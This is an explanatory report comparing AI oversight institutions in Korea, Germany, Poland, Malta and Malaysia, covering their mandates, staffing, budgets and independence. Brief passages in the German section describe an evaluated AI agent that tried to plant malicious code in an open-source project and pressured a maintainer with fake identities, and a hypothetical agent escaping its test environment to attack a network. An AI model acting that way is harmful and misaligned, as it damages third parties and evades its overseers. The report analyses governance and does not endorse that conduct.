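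The evidence then passes from engineers to officials, who have to find a legal duty that applies. If the agent meets the three criteria for high-performance AI, the officials can check whether its developer assessed and reduced the risk. If a customer uses it in an area such as health care, it may be high-impact AI, and the officials can involve NIA. But if it is an ordinary office assistant built on a smaller model, the Act may require little more than notices and labels. The ministry could then have an alarming test result but no clear safety duty to enforce. Several bills would help close this gap. According to 안, one from June 2026 would require companies to limit an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

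The third handover is from the ministry to the company, which the ministry inspects. The agent's dangerous ability does not by itself prove a breach, so officials have to examine what the developer knew about it and how the developer responded. They will probably need the institute's engineers again to judge the answers. During the grace period, the case might stop here, because a weakness that has not yet hurt anybody does not clearly count as serious social harm.

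If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to correct it. A foreign company would receive the order through its Korean representative. The case then goes back to the institute, which has to test whether the correction works but has no right of access to the model. The ministry could perhaps require access in its order, but there is no public example of this.

In the EU AI Office, one case team can follow a problem through most of these stages. In Korea, the case passes to a different body at each stage, and no published procedure sets a deadline for the ministry to respond to the institute's findings. A delay could matter a good deal for software that millions of people already use.

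### Staff and money

Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* cites an executive who handled government relations at a Korean technology company as saying that in April 2025 a single official in the ministry's AI policy division was drafting the enforcement decree, with help from a lawyer. The executive had an interest in clear rules and may have overlooked colleagues who helped. The account is plausible, though, because the ministry had planned to publish a draft by the end of June and did not do so until 8 September.

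According to the same article, 45 people worked on AI policy in the whole ministry, compared with the 140 the EU AI Office planned to employ. The comparison is rough because both figures include people who promote AI. It also predates the Act's entry into force, and the ministry may have hired more people since.

In October 2026 Kim Sun-min, a member of the National Assembly, obtained figures showing that all eight NIA employees responsible for high-impact AI also had other duties. The agency's plans put this work at about 30%, according to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (최, 2026). If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight amount to 2.4 full-time posts. They are supposed to advise companies, support impact assessments and prepare a system of checks for fields as different as medicine and lending. NIA's head said he would consider adding staff.

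A team this small may be enough while the ministry considers hardly any service high-impact, but it would be too small if the revised guideline classed ordinary hiring and loan software as high-impact. The ministry therefore has a practical reason to keep the definition narrow.

The government's draft budget for 2027 allocates 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, or 0.3% of the science ministry's total, and 6.149 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much. The ratio was 36 to one in 2024, 박 reported from figures obtained by another member of the Assembly.

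The ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety, because processors cost much more than inspectors. One project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Safety spending is also up 36% in a year. However, the 27.4 billion won has to cover model testing, work on deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments, so there may not be much left to pay inspectors.

More money might not be enough for the ministry to hire technical inspectors. In July 2026 it set up a separate team, with no oversight role, to build AI services for the public and for government offices, and it struggled to recruit engineers. It advertised 26 specialist posts and selected 11 people, but four withdrew, leaving about seven, according to the news site inews24.

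The normal pay ceiling for 23 of the 26 posts was below 100 million won a year. AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned about 107 million won on average in early 2025, and some at large companies earned 200 million including bonuses. The gap is modest for an average developer but very wide for the best ones. Pay may not have been the only obstacle, since the opposition said the team duplicated existing projects and wanted to cancel its entire 2027 budget. An inspector's job might be more secure, but under the same pay rules it would attract few leading specialists.

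### Should Korea keep the work divided?

The main argument for dividing the work is that companies are more open with scientists than with enforcers. The division also protects the science, since researchers who don't enforce the law have no reason to exaggerate a danger to support a fine, or to play one down because the ministry has already cleared the product.

In practice, Korea gets only part of these benefits. The institute has not yet gained early access to new models through trust. Although testing and enforcement are in different offices, both are under the science minister, who also promotes Korean AI. Legal independence would do more for the institute's scientific credibility than its current separation from the inspectors does.

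A joint body could issue an order based on a test result without transferring the case between agencies. It would also bring Korea's few experts together, which is a strong argument for a joint body when the country has six technical evaluators and eight part-time staff working on high-impact AI.

But merging them now would probably be a mistake. The institute would lose some of the companies' trust and gain powers that the ministry hardly uses, backed by fines that large companies can ignore. A better first step would be to regulate handovers between the two by giving the ministry a deadline for answering the institute, like the four months that the EU AI Office has to answer a national authority. The ministry could also be required to publish its reasons where secrecy allows. These changes would take few resources and leave the institute's scientific role intact.

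### The safety plan promised for December 2026

The ministry may address some of these problems in a national AI safety plan, which it promised to complete by December 2026 but had apparently not published by 9 December. *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026) lists three draft strategies: a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger capacity to deal with advanced AI, and protection for people who use AI in daily life.

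From October, a working group of about 25 people reviewed the strategies. Its members include experts in technology and law, and come from the ministry, the strategy committee, the institute, NIA, Korean and foreign AI companies, and other organisations. The group includes the professions and institutions that a real case would involve, but the companies are also helping to shape a plan for their own oversight.

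The first strategy could settle who must act on a dangerous test result, and the second could provide more evaluators and inspectors. The ministry has not said how many people it would hire or whether it would seek a right to access models. It drafted its 2027 budget before the working group first met, so any large increase in staff would need extra money from the National Assembly or wait until 2028.

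## Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute: a unit assembled from two regulators

Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute opened in Berlin on 31 August 2026. It draws its expertise from two regulators, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which oversees cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways. The institute has no power to regulate. Its mandate resembles that of Korea's institute, although Korea's started inside a laboratory rather than with two enforcement agencies.

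### From a council decision to a "virtual" institute

The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, has been in charge of political coordination on security since the summer of 2025 (Zinn, 2026). On 8 June 2026 it decided to found the institute, which would analyse the abilities and risks of advanced models and develop common standards with other countries, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

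Germany had already promised in Seoul in May 2024 to support such institutes. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register from a centre that studies AI risks, calls for an independent scientific institute rather than a regulator. Anthropic's model Mythos finally drew wide attention to the subject. Anthropic had warned that the model could find weaknesses in operating systems, and Germans debated whether criminals might use it against their banks. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the German government had no access to the model at first.

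The government planned a "virtual" start so that work could begin before it had chosen a site. In early August, according to Pralle and colleagues, a digital ministry spokesperson said the "nucleus" drawn from the two agencies was already working and was in contact with the AI Office and with counterparts in France and Britain. The digital and interior ministries, which jointly set up the institute, formally announced it on 31 August. They held no ceremony or photo opportunity, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

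Germany opened its institute twelve weeks after deciding to create it, which is quick for a public body, by relying on capacity it already had. Britain spent its first eleven weeks recruiting leading researchers, according to Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026).

### British template, European division of labour

Germany's institute is openly inspired by Britain's. Bitkom wanted Germany to copy the British institute's start-up style of working as well as its tasks, but so far the German institute is closer to a joint project of two conventional authorities.

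The German government intends the institute to give it scientific advice and complement the EU AI Office, with no enforcement role. Pralle and colleagues justify having both bodies on the grounds that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, while each member state remains responsible for its own national security. For example, a model unusually good at attacking control software used mainly in German waterworks might greatly worry the German government without being a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

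Germany's institute is probably not modelled directly on Korea's. Bitkom and Tech Policy Press mention the Korean institute only in lists of countries that already have one. Still, both countries have a testing body without regulatory powers alongside a regulator that has them. In Germany, though, that regulator is mostly the Bundesnetzagentur, which is also one of the two agencies behind the institute. The institute may also have to send findings about general-purpose models to the European Commission, because only the Commission can enforce the EU's rules for those models.

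### Security from one agency, safety from the other

In the first phase, the BSI covers the "security" of advanced models and the Bundesnetzagentur covers their "safety". Security usually means protection against people who intend harm, such as a hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's systems, while safety usually means preventing harm that nobody intended. The two can overlap. If an agent leaves its test environment on its own initiative and attacks another company's network, a safety failure has caused a security incident, and both agencies would have reason to investigate.

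The BSI is better prepared than the Bundesnetzagentur. It led the government's work on AI security before the institute existed, and it was the agency in contact with Anthropic about Mythos. The Bundesnetzagentur's role in AI is much newer. It became the market surveillance authority, national contact point and complaints office for the AI Act when the German law implementing the Act took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), about a month before the institute opened. The agency has long experience of applying rules to technical industries, but finding out what an unreleased model can do is different work from checking a product against a legal standard.

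Both regulators probably lack some of the expertise the institute would need. The proposals that Pralle and colleagues summarise would have the institute study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the loss of control over AI. To judge whether a model helps somebody make a pathogen, the institute would need a biologist who knows which steps are difficult, as well as an engineer who can get past the model's refusals. A cybersecurity office and a network regulator are unlikely to employ either the biologist or a specialist in loss of control.

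The government has apparently not published the institute's staff total, its budget or the name of its head. It is also unclear whether the BSI and Bundesnetzagentur staff have moved to the institute or work for it from their original agencies. On 23 September, a Berlin conference held a panel on building the institute. The listed speakers came from the Bundesnetzagentur, the BSI and the British institute, according to AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026). None was listed under the German institute's name, which suggests that it did not yet have a public head.

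Bitkom had instead recommended that the government first hire a technical head with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team, because good researchers go where other good researchers are. A head who arrives later will inherit a division of labour that suited two existing agencies.

### Regulators' staff in a body that does not regulate

The BSI has said that the institute will not regulate or carry out market surveillance. This may not reassure a developer whose confidential test results go to people employed by a regulator.

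If a company lets the institute test an unreleased model, the evaluators may find that its safeguards against hacking requests are weak. The Bundesnetzagentur cannot fine the company under the model rules, but Pralle and colleagues point out that it can ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary for the Bundesnetzagentur's own market surveillance. A result that the company shared voluntarily could therefore lead to a formal case in two steps. The BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security.

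Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could pass on only general findings that do not identify a developer. For example, it might tell the two agencies that several current models can now find a certain type of software flaw, but not which models. This would protect the companies but withhold the detail a regulator needs to act. The rule would also be hard to apply to people who work for both the institute and an agency, since an official who returns to the Bundesnetzagentur would still know what a test showed. Germany could bar such officials from cases involving a developer whose model they had tested. Having the institute hire its own evaluators would be a more lasting solution.

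### What persuades developers to share

In theory, companies are more open with a body that cannot punish them. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), another entry in the lobbying register, supports the plan for a German institute and offers the company's experience from abroad, but does not promise access to models.

The British and Korean institutes both lack regulatory powers, but only the British one has tested models before their release, so lacking those powers is not enough to win access. Bitkom offers another explanation: developers open their models to the British institute because they benefit from its competence. If that is right, hiring excellent evaluators matters more than exactly how separate the institute is from the regulators. Pralle and colleagues add that, according to recent reporting, even the British institute can struggle to see a model before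 release.

Separation also has drawbacks. Martin Wählisch of the University of Birmingham, writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to criticise them for fear of losing access. A company can also mention the government's tests in its own reports without disclosing the results or what it changed in response. He also asks which authority could demand a correction after a serious finding, when the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office would have to be involved, and when the public should know. Germany does not appear to have answered these questions. Korea has the same gap between its institute and its ministry.

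The two concerns conflict, because strict confidentiality protects the institute's access to models but makes it harder to act on a dangerous result. One compromise would be to keep ordinary results confidential but require the institute to tell the Commission about severe findings, such as a model giving substantial help with a biological weapon. A short, published list would define which findings must be reported, so developers would know the terms before handing over a model, though some would still refuse.

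### A narrow or a broad remit

The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity. Bitkom calls for a tightly limited remit, but one that covers more than the council's decision, including offensive cyber abilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would exclude employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics because other bodies already deal with them.

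Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want the institute to cover much of what Bitkom would exclude, including privacy, ethics and the use of AI in hiring, health care and policing. DFKI staff and colleagues from three other institutions have also written a detailed proposal for a German institute. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, one of them, Kevin Baum, describes the proposed structure as "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI developers, industry, science and the two agencies. This could give the institute access to professions it lacks without hiring from all of them, but it would depend on partners who have other work to do.

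The digital ministry has announced that the institute will grow and cover more subjects in a second phase, but it has not fully defined those subjects. The institute will also assess the opportunities of advanced AI and pass security findings on to businesses and civil society.

The institute's remit determines whom it should hire. Bitkom's version calls for security researchers, weapons specialists and people who can write a briefing for the chancellery. The DFKI researchers' version also calls for lawyers, social scientists and people who know how a hospital or job centre works. A new institute would struggle to recruit both groups, so starting with the narrower remit seems sensible. The Bundesnetzagentur can already take complaints about AI systems that break the law, but Germany has few people who can test the most advanced models.

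Having the institute assess opportunities is harder to defend, because it creates the same conflict between promoting AI and scrutinizing it that the AI Office and the Korean institute already have. Even Bitkom, whose members sell AI, wanted other parts of government to handle questions of competitiveness so that the institute could resist political pressure.

The government also has to decide which models count as advanced. Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute should cover more than the AI Act's general-purpose models with systemic risk, because a specialised model can be just as dangerous. Their example is a genome language model, which learns patterns in DNA instead of text and could help someone design a pathogen. They also warn that a very wide definition would overstretch the institute, and that developers will hesitate to share models if its remit might later expand towards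 regulation.

### Berlin, for the first phase

The government chose Berlin for the first phase because it wanted the institute close to the ministries. Saarland had campaigned for Saarbrücken, Bavaria for Munich, and some members of parliament for Dresden or Darmstadt. Saarland had the most developed bid. Saarbrücken has a university, the AI research centre DFKI, the CISPA cybersecurity centre, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both agencies, and the state offered to cover the institute's rent for a time.

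The institute's location for the second phase is apparently still undecided, and Saarland intends to try again. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because advising the government at short notice may involve classified material and frequent meetings. They mention that the foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters from Pullach in Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. Saarland's argument is partly about regional development, a legitimate aim that has little to do with testing models. Leaving the matter open could also make hiring harder, since a researcher with a family may not accept a job in Berlin that could move to Saarbrücken two years later.

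### The case for a state-owned company

In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal structure. Pralle and colleagues still described the legal form as undecided when they updated their report in mid-October, and there has apparently been no announcement since.

They and Bitkom favour a GmbH, a German limited company, with the federal government as its only owner, mainly because of pay. A federal rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, bars bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The government has apparently not published salaries for the institute, but the gap between market pay and public pay scales is growing. Pralle and colleagues cite a finding by the payroll company Rise that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45% since 2023.

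Even with the British institute's budget, a German institute could not offer British-style salaries while the pay rule applied to it. Bitkom puts the British budget at about €76 million and the staff at more than 250, which works out to roughly €300,000 per person, including equipment and other costs. It wants a similar budget for Germany, with at least €100 million in total for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, released in stages as the institute recruits top staff.

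Germany already has a company of this type. SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, funds risky inventions, and a 2023 law lets it decide to pay more where there are compelling reasons. The same law lets it spread 30% of its yearly federal funding across financial years. Under that rule, an institute with €75 million a year could save €22.5 million in a quiet year and spend it on computing power when an important model appeared, without waiting for the next budget.

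But a company does not get these freedoms automatically. Parliament granted them to SPRIND by law and would have to do the same for the institute. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly and that parliament then pass a law on pay and access to classified information. Until that law passed, the company would face the same pay limit as the two agencies while recruiting its founding team. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law body could obtain similar exemptions. If it could, Germany might not need a company.

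### Objections on accountability

The strongest objection to a GmbH is that parliament loses some of its yearly influence over how public money is spent if the institute can carry funds over from one year to the next. Higher salaries could also cause resentment among specialists at the BSI, who might do similar work for less, and could tempt them to leave an agency that needs them.

Pralle and colleagues answer that company law gives the government plenty of control. As sole owner, it would appoint the managing director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. This addresses the worry that nobody would be in charge, but it could weaken scientific independence, since a minister who can instruct the director could also discourage an embarrassing publication. Tech Policy Press cites the American institute as a warning. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed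 it and shifted its mission towards national security, innovation and competitiveness. The German company's founding documents could protect its freedom to publish, with exceptions for classified findings, though a law would protect that freedom better.

If Germany chooses a GmbH, limited liability would generally cap what the federal budget could lose, but somebody harmed by a test might then have a claim only against a company with modest assets. Such harm is conceivable, because in July 2026 an AI agent under evaluation at the British institute tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The German government could promise in law to cover damage from its institute's tests, and it could require continuous monitoring whenever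 an agent has access to outside networks.

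## Poland's AI commission: expertise brought in through a board of regulators

Poland has set up a new regulator, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish), to enforce the EU's AI Act. Four existing regulators each fill one of the seven seats on its board. Employees of the Ministry of Digital Affairs do the commission's daily work.

### What the AI Act requires of member states

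The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, but national authorities are responsible for most systems. Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems, handles complaints and imposes penalties. A notifying authority approves the outside bodies that check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Both must act "independently, impartially and without bias", but each country chooses which institutions take on these roles, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026).

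In early 2026, nine of the 27 member states had officially named their authorities, ten had proposed them and eight had announced nothing. Of the 19 with a decision or a proposal, 17 divided market surveillance among several bodies, nearly all of which already existed. The other two, Lithuania and Poland, chose a single authority.

| Country | Market surveillance authorities, named or proposed by early 2026 |
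|---|---|
| France | 14 |
| Ireland | 13 |
| Latvia | 13 |
| Sweden | 11 |
| Spain | 7, including a new AI agency, AESIA |
| Germany | 2 |
| Hungary | 2 |
| Lithuania | 1, the existing communications regulator |
| Poland | 1, a new body |

Dividing the work among existing regulators uses what they already know. A financial supervisor understands how banks decide on loans, so it can tell when a credit-scoring program does something odd. But it also needs people who understand the software. If each of Ireland's 13 authorities hired only three AI specialists, the country would need 39. Ireland planned to ease this problem with a National AI Office, due by August 2026. The office would coordinate the 13 authorities and give them technical help, but it would have no market surveillance powers.

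The Polish government cited the same shortage of specialists as a reason for having one authority. It argued in its impact assessment that separate regulators would compete for a small pool of experts, and that building expertise in each of them would cost more.

Experience with financial regulators partly supports this argument. interface cites a 2000 paper by Abrams and Taylor, who argued that a merged regulator can use scarce specialists more efficiently. However, when Norway had the same examiners inspect both banks and insurers, the loss of specialised knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency. An AI authority has to understand a much wider range of subjects, from education to policing.

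### Who sits on the board

Poland's AI commission draws expertise from other regulators through its seven-member board. The competition and consumer protection authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator each name one member. The chair and two deputies hold the other three seats. Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the official text of the Polish law, sets out these rules.

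The chair must have a master's degree, a significant record in AI and at least three years' management experience in organisations that work in information technology. The deputies must meet the same conditions, so a lawyer with no technology background could not hold any of the three posts. KIG (2024), a Polish business chamber, had asked for broader criteria that would admit people from the humanities. Under the final rules, much of the legal and sector knowledge has to come from the other four members and the staff.

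The data protection, health and labour authorities have no seat on the board, although the AI Act treats many systems used in hiring and health care as high-risk. The chair can invite their representatives, or outside experts, to advise the board, but these invitees cannot vote.

The board decides by simple majority with at least five members present, and the chair's vote normally breaks a tie. The regulators' four members can outvote the chair and deputies if all seven vote, but if two of the four are absent, the chair and deputies have a three-to-two majority. The regulators' influence therefore depends on attendance, yet their members are unpaid for this work and presumably do it alongside their main jobs.

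### A board compared with a case team

In the AI Office, lawyers and engineers investigate together in a case team, and the European Commission makes the decision. Poland also separates the investigation from the decision, but much of its sector expertise may be brought in only at the decision stage.

Suppose a call centre uses software to score how cheerful its employees sound. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Technical staff in the ministry would have to find out whether the software infers an emotion or only measures something like volume. The board can authorise the staff to carry out tasks on its behalf, but only the board can issue decisions and orders about breaches. If a board member then asked for a test that nobody had run, the case would have to go back to the staff. A case team would be more likely to notice the missing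 test at the start.

A board has advantages too. A member from the financial supervisor can draw on its past cases, and a decision that four regulators have discussed is less likely to conflict with their rules. Poland could also combine the two methods by forming case teams in the ministry and borrowing specialists from the regulators.

The board can act quickly because its members can meet online or vote by correspondence. It will have to do so for "individual opinions", which Poland added to the AI Act's requirements. For 150 zloty (about €35), a company can ask the commission how the rules apply to its product. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the company's own interpretation as the commission's opinion.

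A software company might argue that its program for ranking job applicants is not high-risk because a recruiter always makes the final choice. If the commission did not answer in time, it would be bound by that reading. It could correct the opinion later, but the company could not suffer for having relied on it before then. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but it gives the commission a strong reason to put opinions ahead of inspections. The law limits the workload a little, since each application can cover only one issue and a company must wait 30 days before applying again.

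The board can apparently delegate opinions to the ministry's employees, because the law reserves only decisions and orders about breaches for the board. That would save time, but companies would then rely on answers the four regulators might never have seen.

### From an independent office to a ministry unit

The Ministry of Digital Affairs originally wanted the commission to have its own staff. The draft of September 2025 included a Bureau with its own legal personality, 100 staff by 2027 and a budget of about 448 million zloty (€105 million) over ten years. Two foundations, Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat (2024), had welcomed the early plan for a commission, particularly because it would help make supervision independent.

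The Ministry of Finance objected that the AI Act did not require a new central body with its own budget. It first suggested a unit inside the digital ministry and later a commission inside the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then submitted two versions of the bill, one with an independent Bureau and one without. On 12 February 2026 a government committee that reviews bills for the cabinet approved the version without the Bureau. Under that version, the digital ministry would supply the commission's staff, budget and infrastructure.

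The new plan cost about 278 million zloty (€65 million) over ten years, 38% less than the old one, and provided for 70 expert posts by 2027. The number of posts fell by 30%, so most of the saving came from hiring fewer people. The budget averages about €93,000 a year for each post, which has to cover equipment and other costs as well as salaries, so the commission can't pay anything close to what leading AI companies do.

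The impact assessment called for expertise in AI, law and cybersecurity, but interface's account of it gives neither salaries nor the number of technical posts. The pay of the chair and deputies should become public by 31 March 2027, when the chair must include it in a first annual report to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament.

A staff of seventy would be more than twice the size of that at Spain's AESIA, which had about 30 people in mid-2025. But AESIA shares market surveillance with six other authorities, while the Polish commission has to cover every sector itself.

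### Can the ministry's employees be independent?

*The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), a shorter version of the interface study, objects that the ministry administers the resources of a body that is supposed to oversee the ministry's own policy area. The commission's chair does not control personnel either. A January 2026 draft gave her exclusive authority over personnel matters, but the February draft left them to the ministry's director general, with whom she only has to "cooperate".

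The conflict would be clearest if somebody complained about a chatbot that the ministry had introduced for citizens, because the inspector would be investigating their own employer. By law, employees are independent when they act for the commission, but the ministry would still manage their careers.

The government chose this arrangement mainly for financial reasons, and it can cite several safeguards. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house. It can dismiss the chair early only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules. The chair and deputies cannot belong to a political party, and neither board members nor the ministry staff who work for the commission can own shares in companies the commission supervises.

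KIG noted that under the 2024 draft, the prime minister would have picked the chair from a committee's candidates. The chair has since become more independent of the government, while the staff have become less so. A weakness remains in the chair's independence, because if the chair dies or is dismissed, the digital minister decides which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor.

interface compares the Polish arrangement with the AI Office, whose place inside DG CNECT raised similar doubts. The final decision is better protected in Poland, because it belongs to a board with legal independence and not to politicians. There is no evidence that Poland copied the AI Office, though, and the dispute over money is enough to explain the result. Nor does the commission resemble Korea's institute. The closer counterpart is a separate AI safety research centre at NASK, a state research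 institute.

### The first chair and the first months

The bill became law in July 2026. Most of it applied from 11 August, but the provisions on individual opinions, inspections, enforcement proceedings and penalties were to take effect later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* (2026).

The choice of the first chair revived the argument about independence. On 10 September a civil society group and 21 other organisations asked parliament to publish the candidates' names and question them in public, in Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026). A day later there was still only one candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the Ministry of Digital Affairs, as reported by Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*

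Parliament held a public hearing on 15 September, where civil society representatives asked Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence. The Sejm appointed her three days later, subject to the Senate's consent (WirtualneMedia.pl, *Sejm powołał szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI*, 2026). By the end of the month she was giving interviews as chair. Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reports that she trained in computer science and philosophy, and that the first complaints were already coming in. Her background suits a body that has to combine professions, but appointing a ministry official did little to answer the critics.

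By early November the commission had held its first meeting, opened online services for complaints and individual opinions, and started recruiting members for a Social Council for AI, according to KRiBSI's website. Under the February draft, the council would have 9 to 15 unpaid members with expertise in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and human rights. Universities, business chambers, trade unions and others would nominate candidates, and the commission would choose among them. The council's advice is not binding, but the council can ask the Sejm to dismiss the commission's chair for breaking the conflict-of-interest rules, which is a little awkward because the commission selects the council's members.

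The council also helps fill the board, because it names one of the five people on the panel that selects candidates for deputy chair. The commission may have to work without deputies until the council exists, unless a transitional rule allows them to be appointed sooner. The chair and the regulators' four members would then just meet the quorum of five, so a single absence could prevent a decision.

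Krzypkowska told the hearing that her first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work, "undressing" apps, and tools that create sexual images of children. The AI Act's bans on the apps and image tools were due to take effect on 2 December 2026. The consumer protection authority's member may well be useful in cases about apps, but the labour inspectorate, which could help with the workplace cases, has no seat.

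She also presented the commission as more than a body that punishes companies, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She wants its regulatory sandboxes to give small firms technical as well as legal help, and argued that a regulator cannot check a system properly without knowing how customers use it. This should please the industry association PIIT (2025), which had complained that an earlier draft focused on supervision and enforcement. But the sandboxes will need some of the same scarce engineers as the inspections. The commission has apparently not yet announced the result of any inspection.

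## Malta and Malaysia: small central units with few powers

Malta and Malaysia have each set up a small central AI unit without the EU AI Office's legal powers or the testing staff of Korea's institute. Malta's Artificial Intelligence Governance Unit oversees how the government uses AI. Malaysia's National AI Office, which became a company called AI Malaysia in July 2026, coordinates national policy and is preparing the country's first general AI law.

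### Malta: the government's own AI

The Maltese unit is part of the Office of the Prime Minister and reports to the Chief AI Officer, Jonathan Gerada. The Principal Permanent Secretary, who heads the civil service, set it up to give ministries and agencies guidance, training and technical advice on AI. According to the Office, the unit does not replace the regulators or take over the responsibilities of organisations that use AI. It therefore has no authority over a bank's credit-scoring program or a company's chatbot.

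Two existing bodies enforce the AI Act in Malta. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) is the main market surveillance authority and the country's single point of contact, while the data protection commissioner supervises certain high-risk systems, according to Chambers and Partners' *Malta's AI Act Framework*. IDPC's *Data Protection Act* (2025) makes the commissioner responsible for supervising systems used in asylum and visa applications, border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes. The state is the main user of most of these systems, so the commissioner is an outside check on some of the most sensitive ones the unit helps to introduce.

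Since 30 July 2026 the unit has also served as the secretariat of an AI Governance Council, which Gerada chairs. The Council reviews and ranks AI projects from across the government and adopts standards for developing, buying and using AI. It keeps one register of AI systems in operation and another of opportunities to use AI. Its members come from within the administration and together cover law, technology, data, procurement, finance and operations.

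### How Malta reviews a proposed use

The government has apparently not published one overall procedure for approving AI projects. The most detailed rules are in the *Generative AI Tool Usage Policy* (2025) from MITA, the government's IT agency. The policy is binding on public employees and on contractors with access to systems that handle government data. It predates the Council by a year and covers only generative AI, so where the Council's review falls in the steps below is an inference.

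Suppose a benefits office wants a tool that summarises applications and drafts replies.

1. The office considers whether the process is worth automating at all. Gerada's rule is "analyse, simplify and automate", as he told GovInsider's *Malta forms AI Governance Council to put people at the centre*.
2. It assesses the purpose, consequences and risks of the tool, including information security, privacy, copyright and whether anyone can explain how the tool reaches its results.
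3. It chooses a product. Microsoft Copilot and certain OpenAI services are available through the government's IT agency. For anything else, the office needs permission from its chief information officer and must assess whether the tool could disrupt its work.
4. It checks the security marking of its data. Staff may not enter data marked "Restricted" into a tool from outside the official supply, or data marked "Confidential" into any generative AI tool.
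5. The Council weighs the project's public benefit and how well it fits national priorities.
6. Once the tool is running, the office assesses the risks again. An official makes every final decision, the office tells applicants that it used AI, and a human answers complaints.

These rules give the chief information officers a clearer power to refuse a tool than the Council appears to have. The Council can "review and prioritise" projects, but its published functions do not include a veto. The review criteria concern usefulness more than safety, although the Council is also supposed to set ethical standards and arrange reviews of sensitive systems. The policy also has a gap, because an office that finds a requirement technically impossible or too expensive can report this as a risk to be assessed.

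Gerada both promotes and controls AI, much as the AI Office does. He coordinates the government's AI projects, leads the unit that advises on them and chairs the Council that reviews them. Holding all three roles probably speeds up decisions, but a Council chair who wants AI to succeed across the administration may be slow to call a popular project a mistake. The two regulators are outside this arrangement.

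### Malta's staff and suppliers

The unit has not published its staff numbers or a breakdown by profession. Gerada has more than 20 years' experience in IT, including ten as a government chief information officer, according to WhosWho.mt's *Jonathan Gerada appointed Malta's first Chief AI Officer*. Lovin Malta found the salary for his post relatively high for the civil service but well below the pay for private technology jobs with much less responsibility. Because the unit pays its head so far below market rates, it is unlikely to attract many specialists in testing advanced models.

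Much of the other expertise comes from elsewhere. The Council's members bring legal, financial and procurement knowledge from their own departments, and the Council can appoint permanent advisers or invite specialists to discuss a particular system. MITA supplies the infrastructure, and Microsoft and OpenAI supply the standard tools.

The unit and the Council have no authority over these companies as AI developers, but the government has some influence as a customer. Public bodies can use tenders and contracts to require suppliers to use the officially provided tools. The Council's procurement standards could also require suppliers to keep logs or report security problems, for example. But Malta is a small customer for a large American company, so it might have to accept standard terms that a bigger country could renegotiate.

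### Malaysia: from a Cabinet decision to a company

Malaysia's Cabinet approved the National AI Office on 28 August 2024, and the prime minister launched it on 12 December. Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet order establishing National AI Office entered into force* describes the founding act as a Cabinet order. The office had no law of its own. It came under the Ministry of Digital, and one of the ministry's agencies, MyDIGITAL Corporation, housed it and handled its administration.

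The head of Malaysia's National AI Office, Sam Majid, had been chief technology and innovation officer at the communications regulator. At the launch, he said the office was not the gatekeeper of AI in Malaysia. The plan was to decide within 12 months whether it should become a separate agency, or even a statutory body with regulatory power (Chief Chapree, 2024, *National AI Office officially opens its doors*).

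The government chose to make the office a company, and on 28 July 2026 it became AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent corporation under the same ministry. AI Malaysia says the new form gives it a broader mandate, more flexibility and a better chance of attracting specialists, which resembles the case for a state-owned company in Germany. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had said on 8 June in Bernama's *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026) that the change would give the office authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs. That may give it influence over other ministries, but there is no sign that AI Malaysia can demand documents from a private company or order it to change a product.

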